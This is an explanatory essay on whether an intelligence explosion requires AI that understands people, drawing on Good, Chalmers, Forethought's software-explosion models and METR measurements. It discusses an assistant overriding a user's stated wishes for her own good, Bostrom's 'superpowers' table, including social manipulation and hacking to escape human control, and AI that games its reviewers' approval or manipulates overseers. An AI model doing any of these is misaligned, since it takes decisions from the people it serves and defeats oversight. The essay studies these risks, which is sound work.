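# Would an intelligence explosion require AI that understands people better than they do, and should such AI guide them?

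## The question, and the ideas it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical run of rapid gains in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. On most accounts it would end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) sets the threshold at a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

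For decades, the idea of an intelligence explosion was discussed mainly in internet forums and popular books. That has changed because AI now does a good deal of the work of building AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that researchers think the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the speed-up. Specialists still disagree about whether an explosion is possible, when it might come and how dangerous it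 would be, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines these disagreements.

A less familiar dispute is whether AI that had improved itself this far would also have to understand human minds and wellbeing better than humans do. Another question is whether an AI that did understand people that well should guide them. One possible answer is that such an AI would find human thinking flawed and take the lead.

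### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

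Good was partly answering people who saw no point in the project. One of them had said on British television that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He wrote that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

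Good implied that the process repeats but didn't say so. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a first AI creating a second and the second creating a third, each better than the last at intellectual work, including building AI. This is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

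Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his inference relies only on machine design. A machine that far surpassed people at designing machines but was hopeless at everything else, including understanding people, could still design machines that people could not. If those machines were better designers again, the process could continue without any of them needing to write poetry, conduct diplomacy or sense what a friend is feeling.

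Good's conclusion is harder to reach from the narrow starting point. A series of machines, each better at designing machines than the last, would surpass people at machine design. Whether it would surpass them at anything else depends on a further premise, that enough growth in design ability also brings growth in other abilities. This report calls that relation "tracking". Good didn't need the premise because he defined the first machine as better than people at every intellectual activity. Later writers do need it, including Chalmers, who restated the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing.

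Recent definitions mostly don't require this breadth. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They also allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. Two people who ask whether an intelligence explosion requires an understanding of people could therefore be asking about different events, if one uses Good's definition and the other uses Chan's.

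### What "require" can mean

The verb "require" is also ambiguous. In a loose sense, a forest fire requires burning trees, oxygen and ash, because it never happens without them. Burning trees are part of what "forest fire" means. The fire needs oxygen to start and keep going, so removing the oxygen would prevent it. Ash is a result of the fire, so removing ash would not.

Understanding people could be part of the definition of an intelligence explosion, a necessary cause of one, or a result of one.

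As a matter of definition, the answer depends on whose definition we use. If only Good's ultraintelligent machine can set off an intelligence explosion, and if understanding people is an intellectual activity, then a machine that could not understand people would not qualify, however fast it improved its successors. This conclusion is only about what to call the machine and gives no information about what it could do.

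Read as a causal claim, the requirement is about how AI research works. Someone or something has to choose experiments, write code, gather data and decide which results count as progress. If any of these jobs requires knowing what people think or what is good for them, an AI without that knowledge would stall unless a human supplied it. Good believed that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, though that requirement applies to the designers as much as to the machine.

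The claim about results is that once AI has become good enough at improving AI, it will also come to understand people, perhaps late and perhaps as a by-product. If that understanding arrives only at the end of the explosion, the explosion cannot have needed it to start. So evidence that a very advanced AI would understand people does not show that the explosion depended on that understanding.

One person might say that an intelligence explosion requires only AI that is good at AI research, and another might reply that a superintelligence would obviously understand people. They may think they disagree, but both could be right, because the first claim is about what causes the explosion and the second is about what results from it.

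### What "understanding people" can mean

"Understanding human minds and wellbeing" covers at least three skills, and a system could have one without the others. Take Ruth, who keeps the accounts at a building firm and is wondering whether to resign and train as a nurse.

One skill is predicting behaviour, such as whether Ruth will resign by the end of June. A system might get good at this by using payroll records, how long people in her job usually stay, and the fact that she has stopped booking leave for the autumn. It would not need anything like a picture of her thoughts, just as an insurer can set a driver's premium without knowing why he speeds.

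Working out what others believe, want, intend and feel is a different skill, which psychologists call theory of mind. Ruth believes that the firm has passed her over for promotion. This is false, because her manager put her name forward last week, but her whole plan to leave depends on it. She also wants work whose use she can see, she dreads Mondays, and she has not told her husband any of this. Someone who understands her reasons can say what would change if the manager spoke to her tomorrow, which the payroll model cannot easily do. Knowing a person's reasons usually helps with predicting what they will do, so the two skills overlap, but a close friend may know exactly why Ruth wants to leave and still be quite wrong about when she will.

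Another skill is judging wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Some philosophers hold that wellbeing consists in pleasure, some that it consists in getting what one wants, and some that goods such as friendship and achievement count whether or not one wants them. Suppose nursing would leave Ruth poorer, more tired and prouder. These philosophers could agree on every fact about her state of mind and still disagree about whether nursing would be better for her. This skill is also the hardest to score. Anyone can check the forecast at the end of June, and Ruth can correct many wrong guesses about her beliefs, but nobody can ever observe the life she did not lead.

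"Better than they do" also has two readings. An AI might understand Ruth better than other people do, such as her friends or a careers adviser, or better than she understands herself. The second seems harder for her feelings, since she has her own experience to go on, but it may not be harder for predicting what she will do if she is a poor judge of her own resolve.

Caring about Ruth is separate from being able to predict or read her. A recruiter whom a nursing college pays for each enrolment could do both, see that she would be happier where she is, and use all of it to sign her up. He doesn't aim to do her good. This distinction is easy to miss because people tend to credit the intelligent with other virtues. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, attribute that tendency partly to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by one's feelings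 towards it. They note that AI researchers define intelligence more narrowly, as roughly the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of settings. A machine with a great deal of that ability might use it to make paperclips, and need not be honest or modest.

### Values, preferences and who decides

Ruth now gets an AI assistant that can read and send her email. Its makers had to decide what it should aim at. Value specification means stating what counts as a good outcome in a form that an AI system can be built or trained to act on. If they choose "raise Ruth's satisfaction with her job", the assistant could meet the target by finding her a better job or by lowering what she expects of any job. A misspecification is a mismatch between what a system assumes about people or their values and what is true of them.

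Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the difficulty on a larger scale by imagining a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles its listener gives it, literally and throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each on an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. If a similarly powerful machine were told to satisfy human desires, the easier way might be to rewire people so that lying quietly on the ground satisfied them. Both outcomes result from enormous power combined with a literalness that ignores what people would call common sense. People disagree about how well this picture fits AI that learns from human language.

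Ruth's stated preference is what she says or orders now. On Thursday night she tells the assistant to send her resignation letter. Her reflective preference is what she would want with more knowledge and more thought. If she heard about the promotion and slept on it, she might want to stay. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of "ideal preference", a closely related idea, as a promising basis for machine ethics.

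A person's reflective preference can differ from what is best for their wellbeing, though the two often coincide. Ruth might learn everything relevant, think it over for a month, and still choose nursing because she wants to help patients, even though she knows it would be worse for her.

The assistant overrides Ruth if it acts on its own judgement against her stated preference, for example by holding back the letter because it estimates that she would regret it. Deference means leaving the decision to her even when the assistant disagrees. A deferential assistant can tell her that her manager has put her name forward and that it thinks she is making a mistake, but it sends the letter if she still wants it sent.

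Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because the person interfering believes it will improve their welfare. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, says it is controversial because it combines a benevolent end with coercive means.

Holding back the letter for Ruth's sake would be both an override and paternalism, but each can occur without the other. If the assistant withheld the letter because it contained a threat against a colleague, it would be overriding Ruth to protect somebody else. If she had asked it a week earlier to hold any resignation for two days, doing so on Thursday night would override her present order, but her earlier consent makes it at least doubtful that this would be paternalism. The assistant could also be paternalistic without overriding an order,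 for example by hiding the nursing course's dropout rate to spare her worry before she had asked for anything. That would interfere with her thinking, and *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a definition that explicitly includes interference with a person's decision-making, alongside limits on liberty.

### The two questions

The first question is whether an intelligence explosion requires AI that understands human minds and wellbeing better than people do. Definitions aside, there are two questions here, whether such AI is needed to cause an explosion and whether an explosion would produce it. The answer to each could differ between understanding minds and understanding wellbeing. For example, AI progress could conceivably produce excellent forecasts of when Ruth will resign without improving judgements of whether she should.

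The second question is what role an AI should have, from answering questions to making decisions, if it does understand people better than they understand themselves. It comes second because the case for letting AI guide people relies on that understanding. If an intelligence explosion could produce extremely capable systems that misunderstand people, their capability alone would be a poor reason to follow their advice about how to live.

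Good had a version of this second question in mind. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before this condition. Good also suggested a value for the machine. He started from an estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and proposed a "megakeynes", a million times that amount. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

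The claim that such an AI would judge human thinking flawed and take the lead combines several claims that need separate support. The first is that the AI would find fault with human reasoning, which it could do without acting on that judgment. The second is that it would act, which depends on its goals and so on value specification. Often there is also a suggestion that the AI would be right to act, which is a moral claim and does not follow from either prediction. Ruth's assistant may well be right that she has misread her prospects at the firm, but whether that entitles it to hold back her letter is a separate question.

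## The view that skill at AI research is enough

One view is that an intelligence explosion requires only AI that is good at AI research. Chalmers stated this view most exactly in "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", a section of his 2010 paper, where he argued from specific abilities without relying on the notion of intelligence.

### G and H

The argument uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate. H is any capacity that people care about, and he mentions doing science, creating weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these are not self-amplifying. For example, being good at making peace does not make someone good at building better peacemakers, so an explosion in peacemaking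 would have to depend on an explosion in some other capacity. Below, G is skill at AI research and H is understanding of people.

Chalmers measures each capacity with a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. He then defines two ways in which G can track H. Under strict tracking, whenever system a has more G than system b,

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

A system with twice the research skill must then have at least twice the understanding of people. Loose tracking is much weaker. For every level y of H there must be some level x of G such that, for every system a of the relevant kind,

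if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y.

Enough research skill then guarantees any level of understanding one cares to name, though "enough" may be a great deal.

G′ is a system's capacity to create systems with G, measured by the highest level of G it could give a system it builds. G amplifies itself, starting from humans, if humans can build a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in the line of ever-better systems that follows.

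Suppose humans build a first system with δ times their own research skill, where δ is greater than 1. By strict tracking, that system's ability to build researchers is also at least δ times theirs, so it can build a second system with at least δ times its own skill. After n steps, research skill is at least δⁿ times the human level, so it eventually exceeds any limit. If G also loosely tracks H, then H eventually exceeds any limit too. Both conclusions hold "absent defeaters", where defeaters are Chalmers's term for anything that keeps systems from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of motivation.

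H appears only in the second conclusion. If research skill does amplify itself, that is enough to cause an explosion in research skill, even if understanding of people does not improve. Chalmers adds that a system with far less overall intelligence than a person could start the explosion if it could improve itself or design better systems, although he doubts that such systems are easy to find.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system smarter than humans would take complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that engineers might copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards, and that machine learning or artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. Events since then favour Chalmers's reply, because researchers used machine learning to build the systems that now help with AI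 research, and did so without a complete cognitive psychology.

### How closely H has to follow

Chalmers is cautious about whether an intelligence explosion would also produce an understanding of people. He expects intelligence to correlate well with some capacities, perhaps calculation, and less well with others, perhaps wisdom. He finds it more plausible that an explosion would also increase the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy. He also warns that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines.

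His doubts apply only indirectly to understanding people. A miserable system might still know very well what makes Ruth happy. Wisdom is closer to understanding people, at least if it includes judging how a life is going.

Even where loose tracking holds, it can amount to very little. Suppose G and H both start at 1 and G grows by 10% a generation. G then reaches 100 after 49 generations. When H reaches 100 depends on how it is related to G.

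| How H depends on G | H after 49 generations | Generations until H reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| H = G | about 107 | 49 |
| H = the square root of G | about 10 | 97 |
| H = 1 + the base-10 logarithm of G | about 3 | about 2,392 |
| H = 2 − 1/G | about 1.99 | never |

The first row is a case of strict tracking. The square root and the logarithm both satisfy loose tracking, since each eventually passes every limit, but the logarithm's row requires G to grow by a factor of 10⁹⁹. Any real process would run out of some resource long before that. In the last row, H keeps rising forever but never reaches 2. Chalmers informally describes loose tracking as meaning that a large enough increase in G can always produce "some small increase in H". On a generous reading, the last row meets that description, but it doesn't satisfy his formula, under which H must pass every level.

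The last row may also be the realistic one for some kinds of understanding. Forecasts of when Ruth will resign can't exceed 100% accuracy, and they will fall short of that if her decision depends on a phone call nobody could have foreseen. A system that is already 90% accurate has little left to gain, however much its research skill improves.

The numbers in the example depend on the units. No existing scale gives "100 times as good at understanding people" a settled meaning, and choosing a different scale for H could turn the logarithmic row into the first row. Chalmers similarly concedes that if his argument about intelligence works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asks for measures that fit ordinary judgements about what counts as a large difference. That is reasonable, but ordinary judgement gives little help in deciding how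 far a machine has surpassed everyone.

### Building what one lacks

Chalmers then weakens the condition so that G need only track H′, the capacity to create systems that have H. He thinks it "not especially plausible" that better designers will be happier, but somewhat more plausible that they will be better able to create happy systems. Similarly, a population of AI researchers that doesn't understand people might build a system that does, either as their successor or as an offshoot that takes no further part in the research.

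Programmers who play mediocre chess have already written programs that beat grandmasters. This was possible because each chess game has a result, which the program could use as feedback to improve without anyone knowing the best move. Predictions of people's behaviour can also be checked against what they do. Judgments about wellbeing have no comparable result to check them against, so builders who did not understand wellbeing would have trouble telling whether their AI judged it well.

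They would also have to want to build such a system, and Chalmers includes the condition that the designers choose to use the capacity. A line of AI researchers that cared only about faster training might never build one. On this weaker condition, an explosion in research skill makes it possible to build AI with superhuman understanding of people, but does not settle whether anyone will.

### Does research skill amplify itself?

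The discussion so far has assumed self-amplification, which is the main point of dispute about intelligence explosions. Chalmers calls this assumption a proportionality thesis. If a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains compound to only about 21% and there is no explosion. Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. He notes that Turing helped bring about the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of importance.

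A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, and Chalmers suggests why: a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and human brains have limits. AI design may differ in both respects. The parody shows that the form of Good's argument can't settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and that someone has to find out how fast returns diminish.

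In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson imagine that AI has taken over every task in AI research and development, and that the stock of computer hardware then stays fixed. Further progress must come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. If progress speeds up anyway, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

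They explain the mechanism with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. The workforce doubles each time, but the work triples, so progress slows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take two months, one and a half, and a little over one. If this pattern continued forever, the toy model would reach infinite progress by the end of the eighth month, but real limits would prevent that.

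The difference depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. The threshold is 1 because doubling the software acts like doubling the workforce. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much effort, but twice as many researchers supply it, so it takes the same time as the last. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

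This is Chalmers's proportionality thesis in a form that can be estimated, because r already has a value for research done by humans. For computer vision, the research group Epoch estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson report central estimates for other fields of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software was roughly 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed hardware, and the threshold lies within that range.

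Davidson and Houlden went further in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it step by step:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
- They lower it to 3 because the computing power for experiments stops growing.
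- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up.
- They lower it to 1.2 because returns will have worsened by the time AI takes over the research.

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. They combine it with guesses about how much faster software progress would become at first (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8) and how far software could improve before it hits a ceiling (6 to 16 factors of ten). Their simulations give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to trust the specific numbers.

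Removing either of the two upward adjustments brings the median below 1, and both rest on judgement. The doubling, for instance, is a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

Software could still improve a lot with r below 1. In the example with r at 0.7, it improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months, when AI can already do all AI research. Chan's definition of an intelligence explosion requires years of advances in months, so some such bursts might qualify even though they die out.

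Davidson and Houlden do not model how well AI understands people. They represent AI ability as a single number, which measures capability at AI research. Their estimated ceiling can still be roughly linked to the worked example. Suppose, for illustration, that G rose in step with software until it reached the ceiling, growing by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶. H would then grow between 1,000 and 100 million times under the square root, between 7 and 17 times under the logarithm, and slightly less than twofold under the last formula. Depending on the formula, the same explosion could produce a system that understands everyone extremely well or one that is only somewhat better at understanding people than before.

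### Objections to the growth

Sceptics have raised several objections to the assumption of sustained growth. The simplest is that growth that feeds on itself is common but usually stops early, so anyone who expects it to continue until machines far surpass people needs strong evidence. Chalmers himself observes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because resources such as energy are limited. A few estimates of r with wide ranges are better evidence than he had, but they are not strong evidence.

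Another objection is that good ideas get harder to find. They do, but the models already include this through r, which measures how quickly the difficulty rises compared with what the discoveries add. Eth and Davidson point to computer hardware, where ideas also became harder to find, but each doubling of total research spending halved the cost of computing power about seven times over the long run, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be too high. The objection succeeds only if AI software is less like hardware and more like an ordinary field, and Davidson and Houlden partly concede this in their last adjustment.

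A third complaint is that huge gains in inputs produce only modest gains in ability. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs have climbed at a roughly steady pace. This comparison again depends on the units, because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady climb in rating is exponential growth in odds. Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem by counting an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. That is the right quantity for their purpose, though nobody has measured it well.

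Physical limits will certainly matter at some point, but people disagree about how far away they are. Davidson and Houlden argue that human learning is far from those limits, since a brain gets only one lifetime of data, much of it unrelated to the person's work. They admit that estimating the distance involves a lot of guesswork.

The most serious objection is that bottlenecks, above all in computing power for experiments, could hold research back. A million AI researchers sharing enough computing power for a thousand may spend most of their time waiting. The estimates of r come from years in which computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the added computing power. Davidson and Houlden subtract a quarter for this, lowering r from 4 to 3. But if computing power has a weight of two thirds in research and its supply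 stops growing, r falls to a third of its former value. Two thirds is roughly computing power's share of a leading lab's research budget on some estimates. With that weight, the same chain of adjustments would lower r from 4 to about 1.3 and then to about 0.75, which is too low for an explosion.

Their answer is that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs for the best models. Those runs grew along with computing power, so researchers never got to do more of these experiments, and freezing the supply of computing power would slow progress less than the simple arithmetic implies. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting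 how a known method scales is easier than discovering which new methods will scale.

Training time could also be a bottleneck, since the largest runs take months. The reply to this objection is stronger. Developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs, and when Davidson and Houlden built this into the model, the results hardly changed.

Both sides are working with poor data. Counts of researchers or published papers in one field miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models rely on a design feature called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. The true r is higher than the estimates if the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, and lower if it grew faster. Most measures of software progress are averages over several years, so they can't show whether the pace changed. The underlying economic model came from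 studies of whole economies, where research grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply it many times over within months. The model also sets no firm limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. An experiment could provide better evidence by randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets and comparing their software progress.

### What AI has done to AI research so far

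The strongest direct evidence on the speed of AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their previous pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

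The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

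Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

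Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence and pointed out that a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. Even if enthusiasm greatly inflated the ratings, the gap between 12 and 2 is what one would expect if experiments, computing power and coordination hold research back.

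Careful trials have become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers in a new productivity study avoided submitting tasks they would hate to do without AI, which skews the comparison between working with and without it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

None of these measurements shows whether r is above 1. Handing more and more of the work to AI will speed up research for a while whatever r is. The test will come when little work is left to hand over and the gains have to sustain themselves. METR reports seeing no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though according to Infobae, METR has no confidence in that conclusion.

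The gains are also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has recently sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on other kinds of task. So research skill may be improving quickly without similar gains in other skills, at least in the parts of research that are easy to score.

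But AI is not yet doing the research alone. OpenAI describes humans as a core part of the loop, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. Those humans can supply any understanding of people that the work needs, such as what users will find helpful or which answers would alarm them. The present speed-up therefore fits the view that research skill is enough but doesn't test it, because no AI has yet had to do without that help.

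## The view that superhuman AI cannot do without understanding people

The opposite view is that AI could not become superhuman without understanding people. Its supporters can appeal to what "superhuman" means, what the designers of such AI need to know, how today's AI learns, or what a very capable system would have to do. These arguments support different conclusions, and only some are relevant to whether an intelligence explosion could start.

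### The definition

By Good's definition, a machine that was worse at reading people than a skilled novelist or hostage negotiator would not be ultraintelligent. Good also expected the explosion to leave human intelligence far behind. That would not have happened if people could still out-negotiate the machines and see through their lies, however far ahead the machines were in mathematics.

Other definitions leave open whether a superintelligence must understand people. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* counts three conceptions of intelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book with which the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the subject. One of them is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can. A superintelligence must understand people if the standard is "all", but a system that understands them very poorly could still qualify if the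 standard is "most".

The argument is also weaker for wellbeing than for minds. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, so it is hard to say what it would mean for an AI to judge it better than all of them. Even for minds, the argument supports only the definitional sense of "require".

### What the designers need to know

When Good wrote that "we" need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, he meant the human engineers designing the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. On his view, this understanding is therefore needed only to build the first machine.

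The knowledge he had in mind would not have helped anyone understand Ruth, or why she dreads Mondays. Much of his paper develops a theory, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings.

Good cared about meaning because it saves memory. If every proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, a memory that linked wordings would need 10,000 links for each pair of associated propositions, while one that linked meanings would need only one. He concluded that the machine would have to work with meanings too. But he did not think its designers would need a full theory of meaning, because a neural network could learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does, and its teacher might need to know no more about semantics than a child's teacher does.

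The development of language models supports Good's view that an artificial neural network could work, but not his view that its designers would need to understand the brain better. Developers trained large networks on examples without first solving the problems of semantics. Engineers borrowed the artificial neuron loosely from biology, but they did not need a theory of human recall like the one Good tried to supply, or the miniature radio transmitters with which he thought the artificial neurons might communicate.

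Another of Good's remarks has held up better. He thought the machine would need to use ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought it very possible that natural language, or something like it, is essential to scientific imagination. If he was right about that, a machine that did science would have to learn something people made for talking to each other, and it might learn a lot about people in the process.

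### What language models learn first

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model has to predict every type of writer in that text. The model may infer that a certain type of person would have a certain goal, and then produce the words that such a person would write.

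Suppose that in a short story, Ruth's manager recommends her for promotion, and Ruth, who has not heard, writes her sister a bitter letter about the firm. A language model that tracked only the facts would predict a cheerful letter. To predict the bitter one, it needs something that functions as a representation of what Ruth believes. Developers don't have to teach this deliberately, because human writing is full of such cases and training rewards any improvement in prediction. They then train the model further on tasks such as programming, so it gains some grasp of people before it gains most of its research skill.

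This is a good account of how present systems came to model people, but it shows only that they learned research skill and an understanding of people from the same source, not that the first depends on the second. A child who learns French and cooking from the same grandmother does not need French to cook. Testing for dependence would mean removing a model's understanding of people and seeing whether its research skill went too, which would be difficult because the model learned both from the same text. So the argument supports a causal claim about how developers have built AI so far, and AI built differently might not need to understand people.

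It also gives less support on questions of wellbeing. Bengio and colleagues note that the presence of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" in the training text shows only that someone wrote it. Similarly, a model could predict exactly what Ruth's friends would advise her without being any guide to whether their advice is right.

### What a very capable system would have to do

An AI would be better at managing a company, arguing a court case or competing with people for resources if it could predict what people would do. Bostrom's list of six "cognitive superpowers" is the best-known basis for this argument. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes these as skills that might be particularly important for an AI that wanted to take control of the world. According to the summary, Bostrom measures them against the abilities of the other agents around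 the AI. The last column of the table is a rough judgement added to his list.

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for | How far it relies on understanding people |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | Little, if a computer can check the results |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Heavily, when the opponents are people |
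| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | Almost entirely |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware and money, escaping human control | Partly, for example in tricking staff out of passwords |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Little |
| Economic productivity | Making money | Partly, since people are the customers |

Of the six abilities, only intelligence amplification directly drives an explosion. The other five are mostly uses for intelligence an AI already has. Bostrom also suggests that an AI with strong AI research skills might be able to build its own social skills. If so, social manipulation could be a product of the explosion, and the argument supports the claim that understanding people would be too.

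A participant in the reading group's *Superintelligence 8* discussion raised another possibility, that an AI with superhuman powers of social manipulation could start a takeoff by getting human AI researchers to help it. Understanding people would then be one way to cause an explosion, but not a necessary one, since an AI that could do the research itself would not need to recruit anyone. This route also looks unlikely at present, because AI companies already use AI for AI research without being manipulated into it.

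A more mundane version of the argument does concern causes. As long as people do part of the research, an AI has to work with them, which includes making sense of vague instructions and guessing which odd result the head of the team would want to hear about. A system that kept misreading its colleagues would waste their time and slow the work. An AI that does research therefore needs to understand people, though this matters less as people do less of the work.

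### Designs that leave people out

If superhuman AI requires an understanding of people, attempts to build it without that understanding should fail. Some researchers have proposed trying to build it this way for safety reasons.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into designs that do not model human preferences or behaviour. They imagine using an advanced AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The AI's designers first test it on invented cities, and the plans look sensible. If the AI has learned about transport but nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good, but if it has also learned what people approve of, the plan may look good because the AI has fitted it to the reviewers' tastes.

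An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fifth of the plans an AI might propose are good, and reviewers approve every good plan and a tenth of the bad ones. About 71% of the approved plans are then good. If the AI has learned what reviewers overlook, and they approve half of its bad plans, only 33% are. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes a high score weaker evidence of knowledge.

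Their other main worry is bugs. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of an AI's objective, a puzzle-solving AI would become very bad at puzzles, while an AI with a detailed model of human preferences might pursue whatever people most hate. A good psychological model would also make it easier for a faulty AI to hide what it was doing or manipulate the people in charge. They add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

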